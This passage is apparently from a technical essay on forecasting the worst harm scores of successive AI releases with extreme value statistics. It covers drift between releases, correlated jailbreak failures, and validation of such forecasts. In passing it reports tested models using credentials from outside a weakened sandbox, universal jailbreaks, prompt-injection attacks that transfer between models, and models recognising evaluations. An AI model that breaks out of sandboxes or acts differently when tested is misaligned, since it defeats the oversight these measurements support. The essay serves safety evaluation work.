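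But this reply gives up the main reason for using a GEV distribution, which is that theory supports extrapolating beyond the data. Used only as a description, the GEV is one of many three-parameter distributions that would fit twelve points equally well but give different values for the 1,000-release level. The reply also undermines the prior on ξ, because Zhou's estimates from single models are no longer a guide to the ξ of the whole series. In the example above, a prior centred on the correct within-release value of −0.2 would pull the fit away from the 0.08 that best describes the mixture.

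Coles and Pericchi also had mixed data, with rainfall from wet and dry seasons, but they knew from the calendar which season each day belonged to and which would come next. An evaluator doesn't know whether the next release will have weak safeguards.

If weak releases occur at random, the maxima are still iid, and only the GEV form is wrong. But if releases get steadily safer or more dangerous, the maxima aren't identically distributed, and past scores are centred too high or too low to forecast future ones.

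### Evidence that releases differ

The sharpest recent change appears in tests by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its testers put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems, and counted the scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this happened in 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

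We can roughly translate these rates into maxima. If harm scores have an exponential tail with σ = 0.5 and the incidents are as harmful as before, a rate 12.6 times lower has the same effect as making 12.6 times fewer attempts. This lowers the location of the maximum by 0.5 × ln 12.6, or 1.27, about twice the standard deviation of the maxima within a release. A yes-or-no score might not show the change at all, because even at a rate of 3.1%, there is a 96% chance of at least one incident in 100 independent scenarios.

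The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Getting answers to biological misuse requests took 10 minutes on the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours on the later one, using a new attack. If the experts' attempts were independent, this 40-fold difference would lower the location by 0.5 × ln 40, or 1.84, for any fixed budget. They aren't, so this is only a rough guide.

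The change might disappear if evaluators spend long enough attacking each system. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems gave harmful information nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. An evaluator would see a large improvement between the two systems after one hour of attacks on each, but might see none after twenty hours, or even a higher maximum score if the later model knows more.

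The comparison may also mix changes over time with differences between developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that the latest models from different providers take from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. AISI also found much less progress in defences outside biological misuse, so the maximum score over all topics could stay high even if the best-defended topic improves dramatically.

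Capability is changing quickly too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of models' time horizons by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a developer's twelve releases came two months apart, at that pace the last would have a time horizon nearly 70 times as long as the first. METR (2026) also judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, released only two months earlier, on tasks with verifiable answers.

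A more capable model won't necessarily get a higher harm score. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on a standard science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, or less than 10% of the variation). It concluded that safeguards depend mostly on developers' effort. But once a jailbreak works, a more capable model can give more dangerous help. A judge whose top grade means "complete, usable instructions" might miss this difference, because it could give the same grade to instructions for a simple attack and a sophisticated one.

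Some score changes reflect policy decisions more than failures. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Fable 5.1 will search source code for vulnerabilities for any user. If a judge counts that as harmful, looser rules will look like worse safety. Two months later, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Pogorelec, although Anthropic says the new model's safeguards are just as robust. If the extra requests that got through were all harmless, the maximum harm score wouldn't change.

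The changes do not all go in the same direction. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety tests as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5. The meaning of the scores may also be changing, because models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that this recognition shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

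This evidence includes no series of per-release maxima, and several comparisons involve only two or three models. The rough shifts of 1.3 and 1.8 are smaller than the gap of 3 in the numerical case, but they are still two to three times the standard deviation of the maxima within a release. An evaluator should therefore assume that μ varies between releases unless their own data show otherwise.

### Counting records

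A simple check for drift is to count how many releases set a new record for the highest score. If k releases are iid and there are no ties, release i has a 1/i chance of being the highest so far, and these events are independent. The first release always counts as a record. The number of records R then has

mean = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

variance = the sum of (1/i)(1 − 1/i) for i from 1 to k

For twelve releases, the mean is 3.10 and the standard deviation is 1.24. The exact probabilities are

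| Records in 12 releases | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if iid | 8.3% | 25.2% | 31.5% | 22.0% | 9.6% | 3.4% |

An evaluator who wants a false alarm rate below 5% therefore needs at least six records before concluding that scores are rising. The same count can't detect falling scores at that level, because even a single record, the minimum, has an 8.3% chance of occurring if the distribution hasn't changed. To look for improvement, the evaluator should count record lows.

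The Mann–Kendall trend test uses more of the data. It compares all 66 pairs among the twelve releases and counts those in which the later release scored higher. If the releases were iid, this count would average 33 and would be 46 or more about 4% of the time.

To see how often these checks work, suppose the maxima follow a Gumbel distribution with σ = 0.5 and the location rises by 0.1 with each release, from 0.45 to 1.55 over the series. This total is slightly smaller than the shift of 1.27 calculated from the sandbox tests. Under this drift, release i is a record with probability

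(1 − e^(−0.2)) / (1 − e^(−0.2i))

The expected number of records rises only from 3.1 to 4.1, and the chance of six or more is 17%. The Mann–Kendall test does better. On average, the later release scores higher in 45.7 of the 66 pairs, so the count reaches the test's cutoff of 46 about half the time.

If this drift continues, there is a 51% chance that at least one of the next ten releases will score above 3.5. A Gumbel distribution fitted without a trend would treat the drift as extra random variation and put the chance at only about 11%. With twelve releases, passing these tests is weak evidence that scores are stable.

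Both tests can also miss changes that go up and then down, and neither can detect a mixture in which weak releases arrive at random. An evaluator who has kept all the scores can check for differences between releases more directly:

1. Split the attempts on each release at random into ten groups and record each group's maximum.
2. Compare the variation between group maxima from the same release with the variation between releases.
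3. If the releases differ by much more than the variation within them can explain, treat μ as different for each release.

If group maxima follow a Gumbel distribution with σ = 0.5, the average of ten has a standard error of 0.20, so a difference of 1 between two releases would be easy to see. This check requires independent attempts, all scored by the same judge.

Müller and Watson offer a more formal test, based on a statistic that Nyblom introduced in 1989. The analyst fits one GEV distribution to the whole series and calculates each release's score vector s_i, the slope of its log density with respect to μ, σ and ξ. (This "score" has nothing to do with harm scores.) For a Gumbel distribution, the part for μ is

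(1 − e^(−(yᵢ − μ)/σ)) / σ

which is positive when the maximum is above μ. If the parameters are stable, positive and negative values are scattered through the series and largely cancel. If μ rises, the negative ones gather at the start and the positive ones at the end. With C_t standing for the sum of the score vectors from release t to release k, the statistic is

L = (1/k²) × Σ C_tᵀ V^(−1) C_t

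where V is the average information per release and the sum covers all k releases. Usual tests of this kind rely on long series, but Müller and Watson simulate the cutoff for the actual length. They applied the test to only four years of data on the sizes of American cities and firms, using the 30 largest in each year. At the 5% level it rejected stability for cities but not for firms. A correct false alarm rate doesn't make the test powerful, though, and an evaluator with one maximum per release has far less data.

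### Letting the parameters change

If there is drift, the simplest remedy is to let the location depend on something the evaluator can measure:

μ_i = β₀ + β₁x_i

Here x_i could be the release date, the release number or a measure of capability. The evaluator puts priors on β₀ and β₁ and samples them together with σ and ξ, much as before. σ and ξ can vary in the same way, but twelve releases are barely enough to estimate one slope. Extra parameters also worsen the calibration problems described in the previous section.

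With σ = 0.5 and ξ near zero, the standard error of a slope per release is 0.5/√143, or about 0.042. If the estimated slope is 0.1, its 95% interval runs from 0.018 to 0.182. With the average location fixed at 1, the location of the 22nd release could be from 1.3 to 3.8. Even if the trend is a straight line, the chance that at least one of the next ten releases will score above 3.5 is 10% at the lower end of the slope's interval and more than 99% at the upper end.

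A capability measure, unlike a date, offers a reason for the scores to change, but the evaluator must forecast capability before using it to forecast harm scores. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of time. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, its logarithm rises linearly with the date, so the evaluator can't tell from the data which of the two drives the harm scores. AISI's findings suggest that a measure of the effort spent on safeguards would be more useful, though outsiders may not have one.

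Müller and Watson's alternative to a straight line gives each period its own parameters, which follow random walks, so each value equals the previous one plus a random step. The model uses the same formulas that adjust for a change in the number of attempts, but replaces c with α_t, the number of underlying observations relative to a baseline, and replaces μ and σ with m_t and s_t, which describe the population those observations come from. The steps are normally distributed for m and for the logarithms of α and s. An S-shaped function keeps ξ between −0.9 and 2.1.

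The prior controls how far the parameters can move. The standard deviation of a parameter's total change over the series has a prior mean of 0.5 for the logarithms of α and s. For m, that prior mean is the starting value of s. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples all the parameter paths at once, using the slope of the posterior to make long, efficient moves. The likelihood suddenly drops to zero outside the GEV limits, which makes sampling difficult, so Müller and Watson extend it smoothly past the limits and then reweight the draws to remove the effect. Even with 522 periods, sampling takes at most a few minutes.

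They applied the model to American weather disasters from 1980 to 2023 that each caused more than $1 billion in damage. The level that a month's worst disaster had a 10% chance of exceeding rose from $2.7 billion to $13.4 billion. Adjusted for growth in the nation's capital stock, it still roughly doubled, from $6.6 billion to $12.9 billion. The data strongly favoured a model in which both the number of disasters and the distribution of damage could change over one in which only the number could.

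An evaluator with only one maximum per release could not make that last comparison well. When ξ is near zero, the location is m + s × ln α, so a rise in α cannot be distinguished from a rise in m. If the evaluator has kept the number of attempts fixed, it is simpler to set α to 1 and attribute any change to m and s.

A random walk widens the forecast without predicting a direction. Suppose the location of the twelfth release is known to be 1, and each later release adds a random step with a standard deviation of 0.14, or 0.5 for the total change over twelve releases. By the 22nd release the location has a standard deviation of 0.46, and the chance of a score above 3.5 is about 1.0%, compared with 0.67% if the location stays at 1. With so few releases, the estimated step size depends mostly on its prior, so that prior needs the same sensitivity checks as the prior on ξ. Müller and Watson focus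 on testing for change and tracking it within the data. They note that the model can also produce forecasts, but that other assumptions about how the parameters evolve might then be better.

### Return levels that move

When the location changes between releases, the 100-release level changes too, and one option is to calculate it separately for each release. In the example with a drift of 0.1, the level is 3.95 for the 13th release and 4.85 for the 22nd. If the developer still assumes a 1% chance of exceeding 3.95 at the 22nd release, the actual chance is 5.9%.

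For a planned series of releases, it is clearer to report the chance that any of them exceeds a threshold u:

1 − G₁₃(u) × G₁₄(u) × … × G₂₂(u)

As before, the evaluator averages this over the posterior draws. The calculation extends the formula that *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* gives for constant risk. In the example, with all parameters known, there is a 95% chance that all ten releases score below 4.82. Without drift and with μ = 1, the 95% level would be 3.64.

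### What the past can't say about the next ten

All these forecasts depend on how the location will change after the twelfth release. The table below compares scenarios that differ only after that release. In all of them, the location had risen by 0.1 per release to 1.55, with σ = 0.5 and ξ = 0, and the evaluator knows this exactly.

| What happens after the twelfth release | Chance that the next release exceeds 3.5 | Chance that any of the next ten does |
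|---|---|---|
| The location falls by 0.1 per release | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| The location stays at 1.55 | 2.0% | 18% |
| The location keeps rising by 0.1 | 2.4% | 51% |
| The location rises by 0.2 | 3.0% | 96% |

The twelve scores have the same likelihood in all four rows, so they give no reason to prefer one row over another. Data from more past releases would make the estimate of the past slope more precise, but wouldn't show whether the slope will continue. Extending the line therefore adds the assumption that it will, and the model's credible intervals don't include the chance that this assumption is wrong.

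Recent trends in AI have changed pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A line fitted to the earlier period would have been far too flat. The fall in the sandbox results, by contrast, slowed. If the fall from 39% to 3.3% had continued at the same rate, the next figure would have been about 0.3%, but it was 3.1%.

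The evaluator can still use information other than the scores, such as a developer's knowledge of whether the next release will have a new filter or keep the old one. It is reasonable to calculate the forecast under several futures like those in the table, and to state any weights given to them as judgements. It also helps to forecast only the next release and refit the model after testing it, because the four futures give chances of 1.6% to 3.0% for one release but 7.6% to 96% for ten.

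## Whether releases are independent of one another

The iid assumption can fail without drift, because maxima can be dependent even if every release has the same score distribution. Two releases are dependent if knowing the worst score of one changes the forecast for the other, even for an evaluator who already knows μ, σ and ξ. If several releases share a weakness, an evaluator who treats them as independent counts the same evidence several times.

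### Routes from one release to another

| Route | Releases it links | Usual effect on harm scores |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model (the network before safety training) | Versions from one developer, or several companies' versions of an open model | They move together |
| Training on another model's outputs | The copied model and the copying one | They move together |
| Shared training data | Most releases from the same period | They move together |
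| The same test prompts and judge | Every release in the evaluator's series | They move together, even if true harm doesn't |
| Attacks that work on several models | Releases tested after the attack became known | They move together |
| Patches for a weakness found in a rival | One release and its rivals' next releases | They move apart |

Patching instead creates negative dependence, because a high score for one release prompts its developer and others to fix the same weakness, which lowers their next scores. Negative dependence makes an average more precise, so ignoring it overstates the uncertainty. If neighbouring releases had a correlation of −0.3 and others had none, twelve releases would estimate the mean as precisely as about 27 independent ones. But once every developer has fixed the same weakness, all their scores are lower, which is positive dependence.

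Models from different companies can come to share weaknesses when one is trained on the other's outputs. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open-weight models from three families. A jailbreak's strength on one model was a better predictor of its success on another when the two models represented ordinary prompts in similar ways. The researchers then trained three models on answers that models from other families had given to harmless requests. This made the trained models more similar to the ones they copied, and jailbreaks for the trained models then worked better on the copied models.

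*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a stranger version of this route, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, by training on number sequences generated by another model. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute method of fine-tuning, so the effect may matter less for ordinary training.

### Shared errors and shared jailbreaks

The largest studies of dependence between models use multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage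 points in their regressions, so most of the agreement was also present between models from different companies.

The overlap also seems to grow with capability. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement allows for each model's accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

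Using the same judge to score every release may also link their scores. In one study, nine judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Those judges were grading answers as right or wrong, but if a harm judge has a similar bias, its errors will be alike for similar releases.

The most relevant evidence on jailbreaks comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). They pretrained three base models separately on each of 25 datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how often the model failed to refuse each prompt.

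After correction for sampling noise, the correlation between these rates across prompts was 0.984 for two models with the same base model, 0.811 for models with the same data but different pretraining runs, and 0.779 for models with different data. Much of this correlation exists because some prompts are harder than others for every model to refuse. It therefore doesn't show whether a release with a high overall score tends to have related releases with high overall scores, which an evaluator with one number per release needs to know.

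In Chang and colleagues' other results, the dataset explained 49% of the variance in the models' average failure rates, the base model another 32%, and the order of the safety training examples 19%. This split implies a correlation of 0.81 between the average failure rates of two models with the same base model, and 0.49 between those of two models that share only a dataset. The estimates are rough (the 95% interval for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%), and the models had at most a billion parameters.

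Studies that replay successful attacks on other models disagree about how often the attacks transfer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, and a follow-up test that replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks. Of the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the others. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the easier models, worked on Opus 4.5. A correlation coefficient can't represent this asymmetry. A high score for a well-defended release is stronger evidence that other releases will also score high than the same score for a poorly defended one.

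Participants could reuse a successful strategy on other models, which may have inflated these figures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which attacks also transferred well, and whose organisers warned of correlated failures.

*APort Vault* (2026) found the opposite in a test of AI agents that authorise payments. At Levels 2 to 4, only 83 of 2,809 attacks caused a forbidden transfer on any of the 14 models. More than half of the 83 worked on exactly one model, and none worked on more than five. At Level 5, where the models' own instructions told them to comply, 13 attacks worked on 13 models.

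Releases from the same developer may also fail no more alike than releases from different developers. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) divided possible prompts into a grid and recorded the regions where each of five models failed. The failure regions of three Anthropic models overlapped with one another by 48% to 55%, no more than they overlapped with those of models from Meta and Mistral. The largest overlap, 69%, was between the Meta and Mistral models.

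An evaluator's own series is too short to settle whether releases are independent. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compared models' failure rates in five categories of harm and found correlations from −0.30 to 0.97. With only five points, however, even a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.99. If two developers each had six releases that could be matched by date, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about −0.52 to 0.93.

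### Correlated averages and correlated maxima

Two models can score similarly on most prompts and still have different worst prompts. Chang and colleagues tested 91 jailbreak templates on each model. The most effective template was the same for 67% of model pairs with the same base model, but for only 27% of pairs trained on the same data in different pretraining runs, even though their rates across prompts had a correlation of 0.811.

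Two models' scores can be strongly correlated across prompts even when most of their highest-scoring prompts differ. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, for example, 56% of the prompts in one model's top tenth are also in the other's top tenth. The overlap falls to 38% for the top hundredth and 26% for the top thousandth.

*Modeling short-ranged dependence in block extrema* (2020) defines the limit of this overlap as the tail dependence coefficient,

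χ = limit of P(Y is above its u-quantile, given that X is above its u-quantile) as u approaches 1

For normal variables, χ is zero at any correlation below one, so the normal distribution is a risky choice when extremes occur together. Liao, Peng and colleagues (2015) warn in *Dynamic Bivariate Normal Copula* that it can severely underestimate extreme probabilities. However, χ = 0 does not mean independence at realistic thresholds, since the overlap is 26% and independent scores would overlap by only 0.1%.

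Two models' maximum scores could be close, however, even if different prompts produced them. On the tenth of prompts that made one model fail most often, a model from another pretraining run on the same data failed only about 7% less often. The study did not measure how maximum harm scores vary together, so an evaluator has to assume a correlation and check how much it affects the forecast.

### Dependence within a release

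Dependence between attempts on the same release is easier to handle. In a stationary sequence, it has the same effect as reducing the number of attempts from m to θm, where the extremal index θ is roughly one over the average number of high scores in a cluster. Carl and colleagues also require dependence to fade as attempts get further apart. The maximum then still follows a GEV distribution with the same ξ, and the earlier formulas for changing the number of attempts give its location and scale, with θ in place of c.

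A fit to the observed maxima already includes this shift, so the evaluator doesn't need to know θ as long as the search method stays the same. With σ = 0.5 and ξ = 0, if high scores came in clusters of two on the old releases and clusters of ten on the new ones, the location would fall by 0.5 × ln 5, or 0.80. The newer releases would look safer only because the attempts had become more repetitive.

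The evaluator does need θ to calculate, from the maxima, the chance that a single attempt exceeds some score. Carl and colleagues found that the usual posterior for θ gives credible intervals with the wrong coverage, even in large samples, and proposed an adjusted posterior.

### How many releases 24 are worth

Dependence between releases leaves the GEV form of each maximum alone, but it makes the posterior too narrow. Suppose an evaluator has 24 maxima, six from each of four developers. Any two from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, and those from different developers are independent. If v is the variance of one maximum, the variance of their average is

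(v/24) × [1 + (6 − 1) × 0.5] = (v/24) × 3.5

Survey statisticians call the factor of 3.5 the design effect. Dividing 24 by 3.5 gives 6.9, so the 24 releases give about as precise an estimate of the mean as seven independent ones would. A posterior computed as if all 24 were independent is too narrow by a factor of √3.5, or 1.9, and its 95% interval for the mean would contain the true value only about 70% of the time.

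The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but a plausible one, since it is close to the 0.49 for models that share a dataset. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge e-commerce labels, found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Treating developers as independent may therefore be optimistic. The table shows how a correlation of 0.3 between developers would change the result.

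| Releases | Worth, if developers are independent | Worth, if developers have a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 developers, 1 release each | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 4 developers, 6 releases each | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 developers, 12 releases each | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| 8 developers, 6 releases each | 13.7 | 3.0 |

With four independent developers, no number of releases could be worth more than eight independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3 between all developers, the limit is 1/0.3, or 3.3, however many developers there are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar limit for automated judges. Nine judges from seven model families had an average error correlation of 0.39, so they were worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges like them could never raise that above 2.6.

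These figures apply when the forecast is for releases that don't share the old ones' common factor, such as releases from a new developer, on a new base model or in a period with new attacks. If the forecast is for the next release from one of the four developers, and that developer's habits haven't changed, its six past releases are the best evidence available because they share those habits. Twelve releases from one developer might be built on four base models, with three releases on each. If maxima within a base model had the same correlation of 0.81 as the average failure rates above, the twelve would provide only as much information as 4.6 independent releases for forecasting releases on a fifth base model.

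The design effect is also only a rough guide to tails, because it describes the precision of a mean. *Non-stationary max-stable models* (2022) gives a counterpart for extremes, the extremal coefficient, which is the effective number of independent variables among k dependent maxima. It ranges from 1 under perfect dependence to k under independence.

One standard model of dependent extremes, the logistic model, lets us calculate both numbers for the same 24 releases. If each maximum has a Gumbel distribution G and any two from one developer have a correlation ρ, then

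P(all n releases from one developer score at most x) = G(x)^(n^α), with α = √(1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.5 and n = 6, the exponent is 6^0.707, or 3.55. With four independent developers, the total is 4 × 3.55 = 14.2, so 24 releases are about as likely to produce a high score as 14 independent ones. If the dependence were Gaussian instead, the equivalent number would approach 24 at very high scores. The same correlation therefore makes the 24 releases equivalent to 7, 14 or nearly 24 independent ones, depending on the question and the dependence model.

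Li, Yu and Li (2026) had the same difficulty with real data in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*. They found that a panel of 32 judges was worth about 2 votes when measured by right and wrong answers, and 4.2 to 6.5 votes when measured by the variety of the judges' errors.

### Remedies when there are few developers

The simplest remedy is to keep only one maximum per developer and generation. If four developers each have six releases across two generations, this leaves eight maxima. At ξ = 0, the standard error of ξ is then 0.24, compared with 0.14 for 24 independent releases. The eight maxima may still be dependent, because a developer's practices can carry over from one generation to the next. If the correlation between a developer's two generations is 0.5, the eight maxima are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones.

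The evaluator should pick the release by a fixed rule, such as the first in each generation. If the evaluator instead picks the highest-scoring of three releases, the forecast is for the worst release of a generation. With σ = 0.5 and ξ = 0, this choice raises the location parameter by 0.55 if the three releases are independent and by 0.39 under the logistic model.

Grouping releases by developer is convenient, but it may miss links between companies. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well their responses to the same prompts compress together. On all ten benchmarks, pairs whose responses had less structure in common tended to share fewer wrong answers, but the average partial correlation was only −0.22. The method could help an evaluator spot closely related models from different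 companies, but it is too weak to show that two releases are independent.

A hierarchical model keeps all 24 maxima. It gives developer j its own location,

μ_j = β + δ_j, where δ_j is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ

and usually lets the developers share σ and ξ. The sampler draws β, τ and the four δ_j together with the other parameters. If half the variance lies between developers, the estimate for a developer with six releases puts about 6/7 of the weight on its own average and 1/7 on the average for all developers. The evaluator can forecast that developer's next release from its own μ_j, or draw a new δ to forecast a release from a fifth developer.

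The drawback is that four developers provide very little information about τ. Even if the evaluator knew all four locations exactly, the 95% interval for τ would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times their standard deviation. Suppose that standard deviation is 0.64, with β = 1, σ = 0.5 and ξ = 0. The chance that the first release from a fifth developer exceeds 3.5 is then 0.9% at the lower end of the interval and about 19% at the upper end. The prior on τ will largely determine where in that range the forecast falls, so it needs the same sensitivity checks as the prior on ξ.

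A hierarchical model can also get joint failures wrong. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (Davison, Padoan and Ribatet, 2012) compared several kinds of model on Swiss rainfall. Hierarchical models fitted the rainfall at single locations better but fitted the joint distribution of extremes poorly. They usually treat the maxima as independent once the parameters are known, so they cannot represent one storm that hits several places. *Discussion of "Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes"* (2012) replies that they serve a different purpose, describing how the distribution varies from place to place. By that argument, an evaluator could use developer effects to forecast one release, but would need a model of tail dependence to forecast several together.

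A third option is to keep the ordinary likelihood and correct the width of the posterior. Multiplying the densities of dependent maxima gives a composite likelihood. *Bayesian Inference from Composite Likelihoods* (2009) shows that the resulting posterior can differ considerably from the full-likelihood posterior, and proposes two adjustments that gave credible intervals appropriate coverage in simulations. A crude version for the 24 releases is to raise the likelihood to the power 1/3.5, which makes them count as 6.9 independent releases. But the evaluator still has to supply the correlation, and the right power for ξ may differ from the one for the mean.

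### Several releases failing at once

The most serious form of dependence is a shared shock, such as a new attack that works on most models. The table compares two invented situations in which each of the next ten releases has a 2% chance of exceeding a dangerous score. In the first, the releases are independent. In the second, there is a 3% chance that somebody finds such an attack. Each release's chance of exceeding the score is 50% if the attack is found and about 0.5% if it isn't.

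| Event | Independent releases | Possible shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| A given release exceeds the score | 2% | 2% |
| At least one of ten does | 18% | 7.9% |
| Three or more of ten do | 0.09% | 2.8% |

The shock lowers the chance of at least one failure, because failures tend to happen together, but it makes three or more failures about 33 times as likely. A developer who can withdraw one faulty release and fall back on another would care most about the bottom row. An evaluator who reported only the chance of at least one failure would make the more dangerous situation look safer.

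In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, near-copies of one attack worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Joint failures can be far more common than independence predicts. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

An evaluator can look for shared weaknesses by running the attack that produced each release's maximum on every other release still available. Scores from these replays should not be added to the series of maxima, because the replays would test some releases harder than others. Replays also cover only attacks that somebody has already found. If no shock occurred during the period of the twelve past releases, their scores would reflect the 0.5% risk and would contain no information from which a GEV model could estimate the other 1.5 percentage points.

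## How extreme value forecasts have performed on language models

Researchers have compared extreme value forecasts with later scores, but apparently only within single models. Those tests are easier than forecasting a new release because the model stays the same, the early and late scores usually come from one source, and researchers can generate thousands of them. Success in these tests shows that the method works when its main assumption holds. Failure is more informative, because a forecast that fails the easier test has little chance of working across releases.

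### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 prompts

Jones and colleagues published their tests in February 2025. They wanted to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from a sample of 100 to 1,000. The prompts asked about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The method has four steps:

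1. Convert each prompt's elicitation probability p to the score ψ = −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores.
2. Estimate the share of all prompts that would score above each of the ten. For the i-th highest of M prompts, this is about i/(M + 1).
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares, with ψ on the other axis.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score, and convert it back to a probability.

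A straight line here means an exponential tail, so the method fixes ξ at zero on the transformed scale. It gives a single plug-in value with no uncertainty interval.

Suppose the line shows one prompt in 100 scoring above −2.5 and one in 1,000 scoring above −2.0, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.0005% and 0.06%. Each tenfold step adds 0.5, so two more steps give a score of −1.0 for one prompt in 100,000, or a probability of 6.6%. A sample whose worst prompt works about once in 1,600 tries therefore leads to a forecast that a larger set will contain one that works once in 15. If those two steps each added 0.6 instead of 0.5, the forecast would be 10.8%.

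Jones and colleagues measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. Their forecasts had an average error of 1.7, a factor of about 50. A baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the transformed scores had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 230. The table averages their results over the nine deployment sizes.

| Prompts in the sample | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, log-normal baseline |
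|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The line's advantage over the baseline comes mostly from larger samples. With a sample of 100 prompts and a deployment of 10,000, the line did slightly worse.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.4 powers of ten.

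The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Even a forecaster who knew the target exactly would be too low in 63% of cases, because the target is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and the highest of n prompts exceeds that score 63% of the time. A 100-release level will probably be exceeded within 100 releases for the same reason. The line was therefore biased upwards by more than it appears when 34% is compared with the 50% that Jones and colleagues give for an unbiased method. A safety forecast is better too high than too low, but nobody chose how large this bias would be.

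Errors were much smaller for less rare behaviour. In one test, Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of dangerous information. The average error was 0.17, a factor of 1.5, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether any prompt would produce the information more than half the time. The method was less useful for comparisons. When Jones and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would find the more dangerous prompt for the same money, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner.

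Forecasting from twelve past releases to ten future ones is harder than forecasting from 100 prompts to 10,000, even though the extrapolation is far shorter. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of prompts from one generator with one instruction and gave them to one model, so the scores were iid by construction. They did not study what happens when the two sets differ. The top ten of 1,000 prompts are also the top 1%, well into the tail, whereas the top ten of twelve releases are nearly the whole series.

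These results date from early 2025, and the models tested are now several generations old. Later work has extended the method. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a small number of attempts to predict an attack's success rate over many. It also describes cases where an attack that does worse than another with one attempt does better with many. The ranking of two releases could change in the same way, so an evaluator who made 1,000 attempts on each can't assume that the safer one would still be safer after a million.

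### Three sources of error

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, published in May 2026, Schwarzer and Niekum work out why these forecasts go wrong. They split the error in the forecast of the highest score roughly as follows:

forecast − actual maximum ≈ noise + curvature − gap from a missing kind of input

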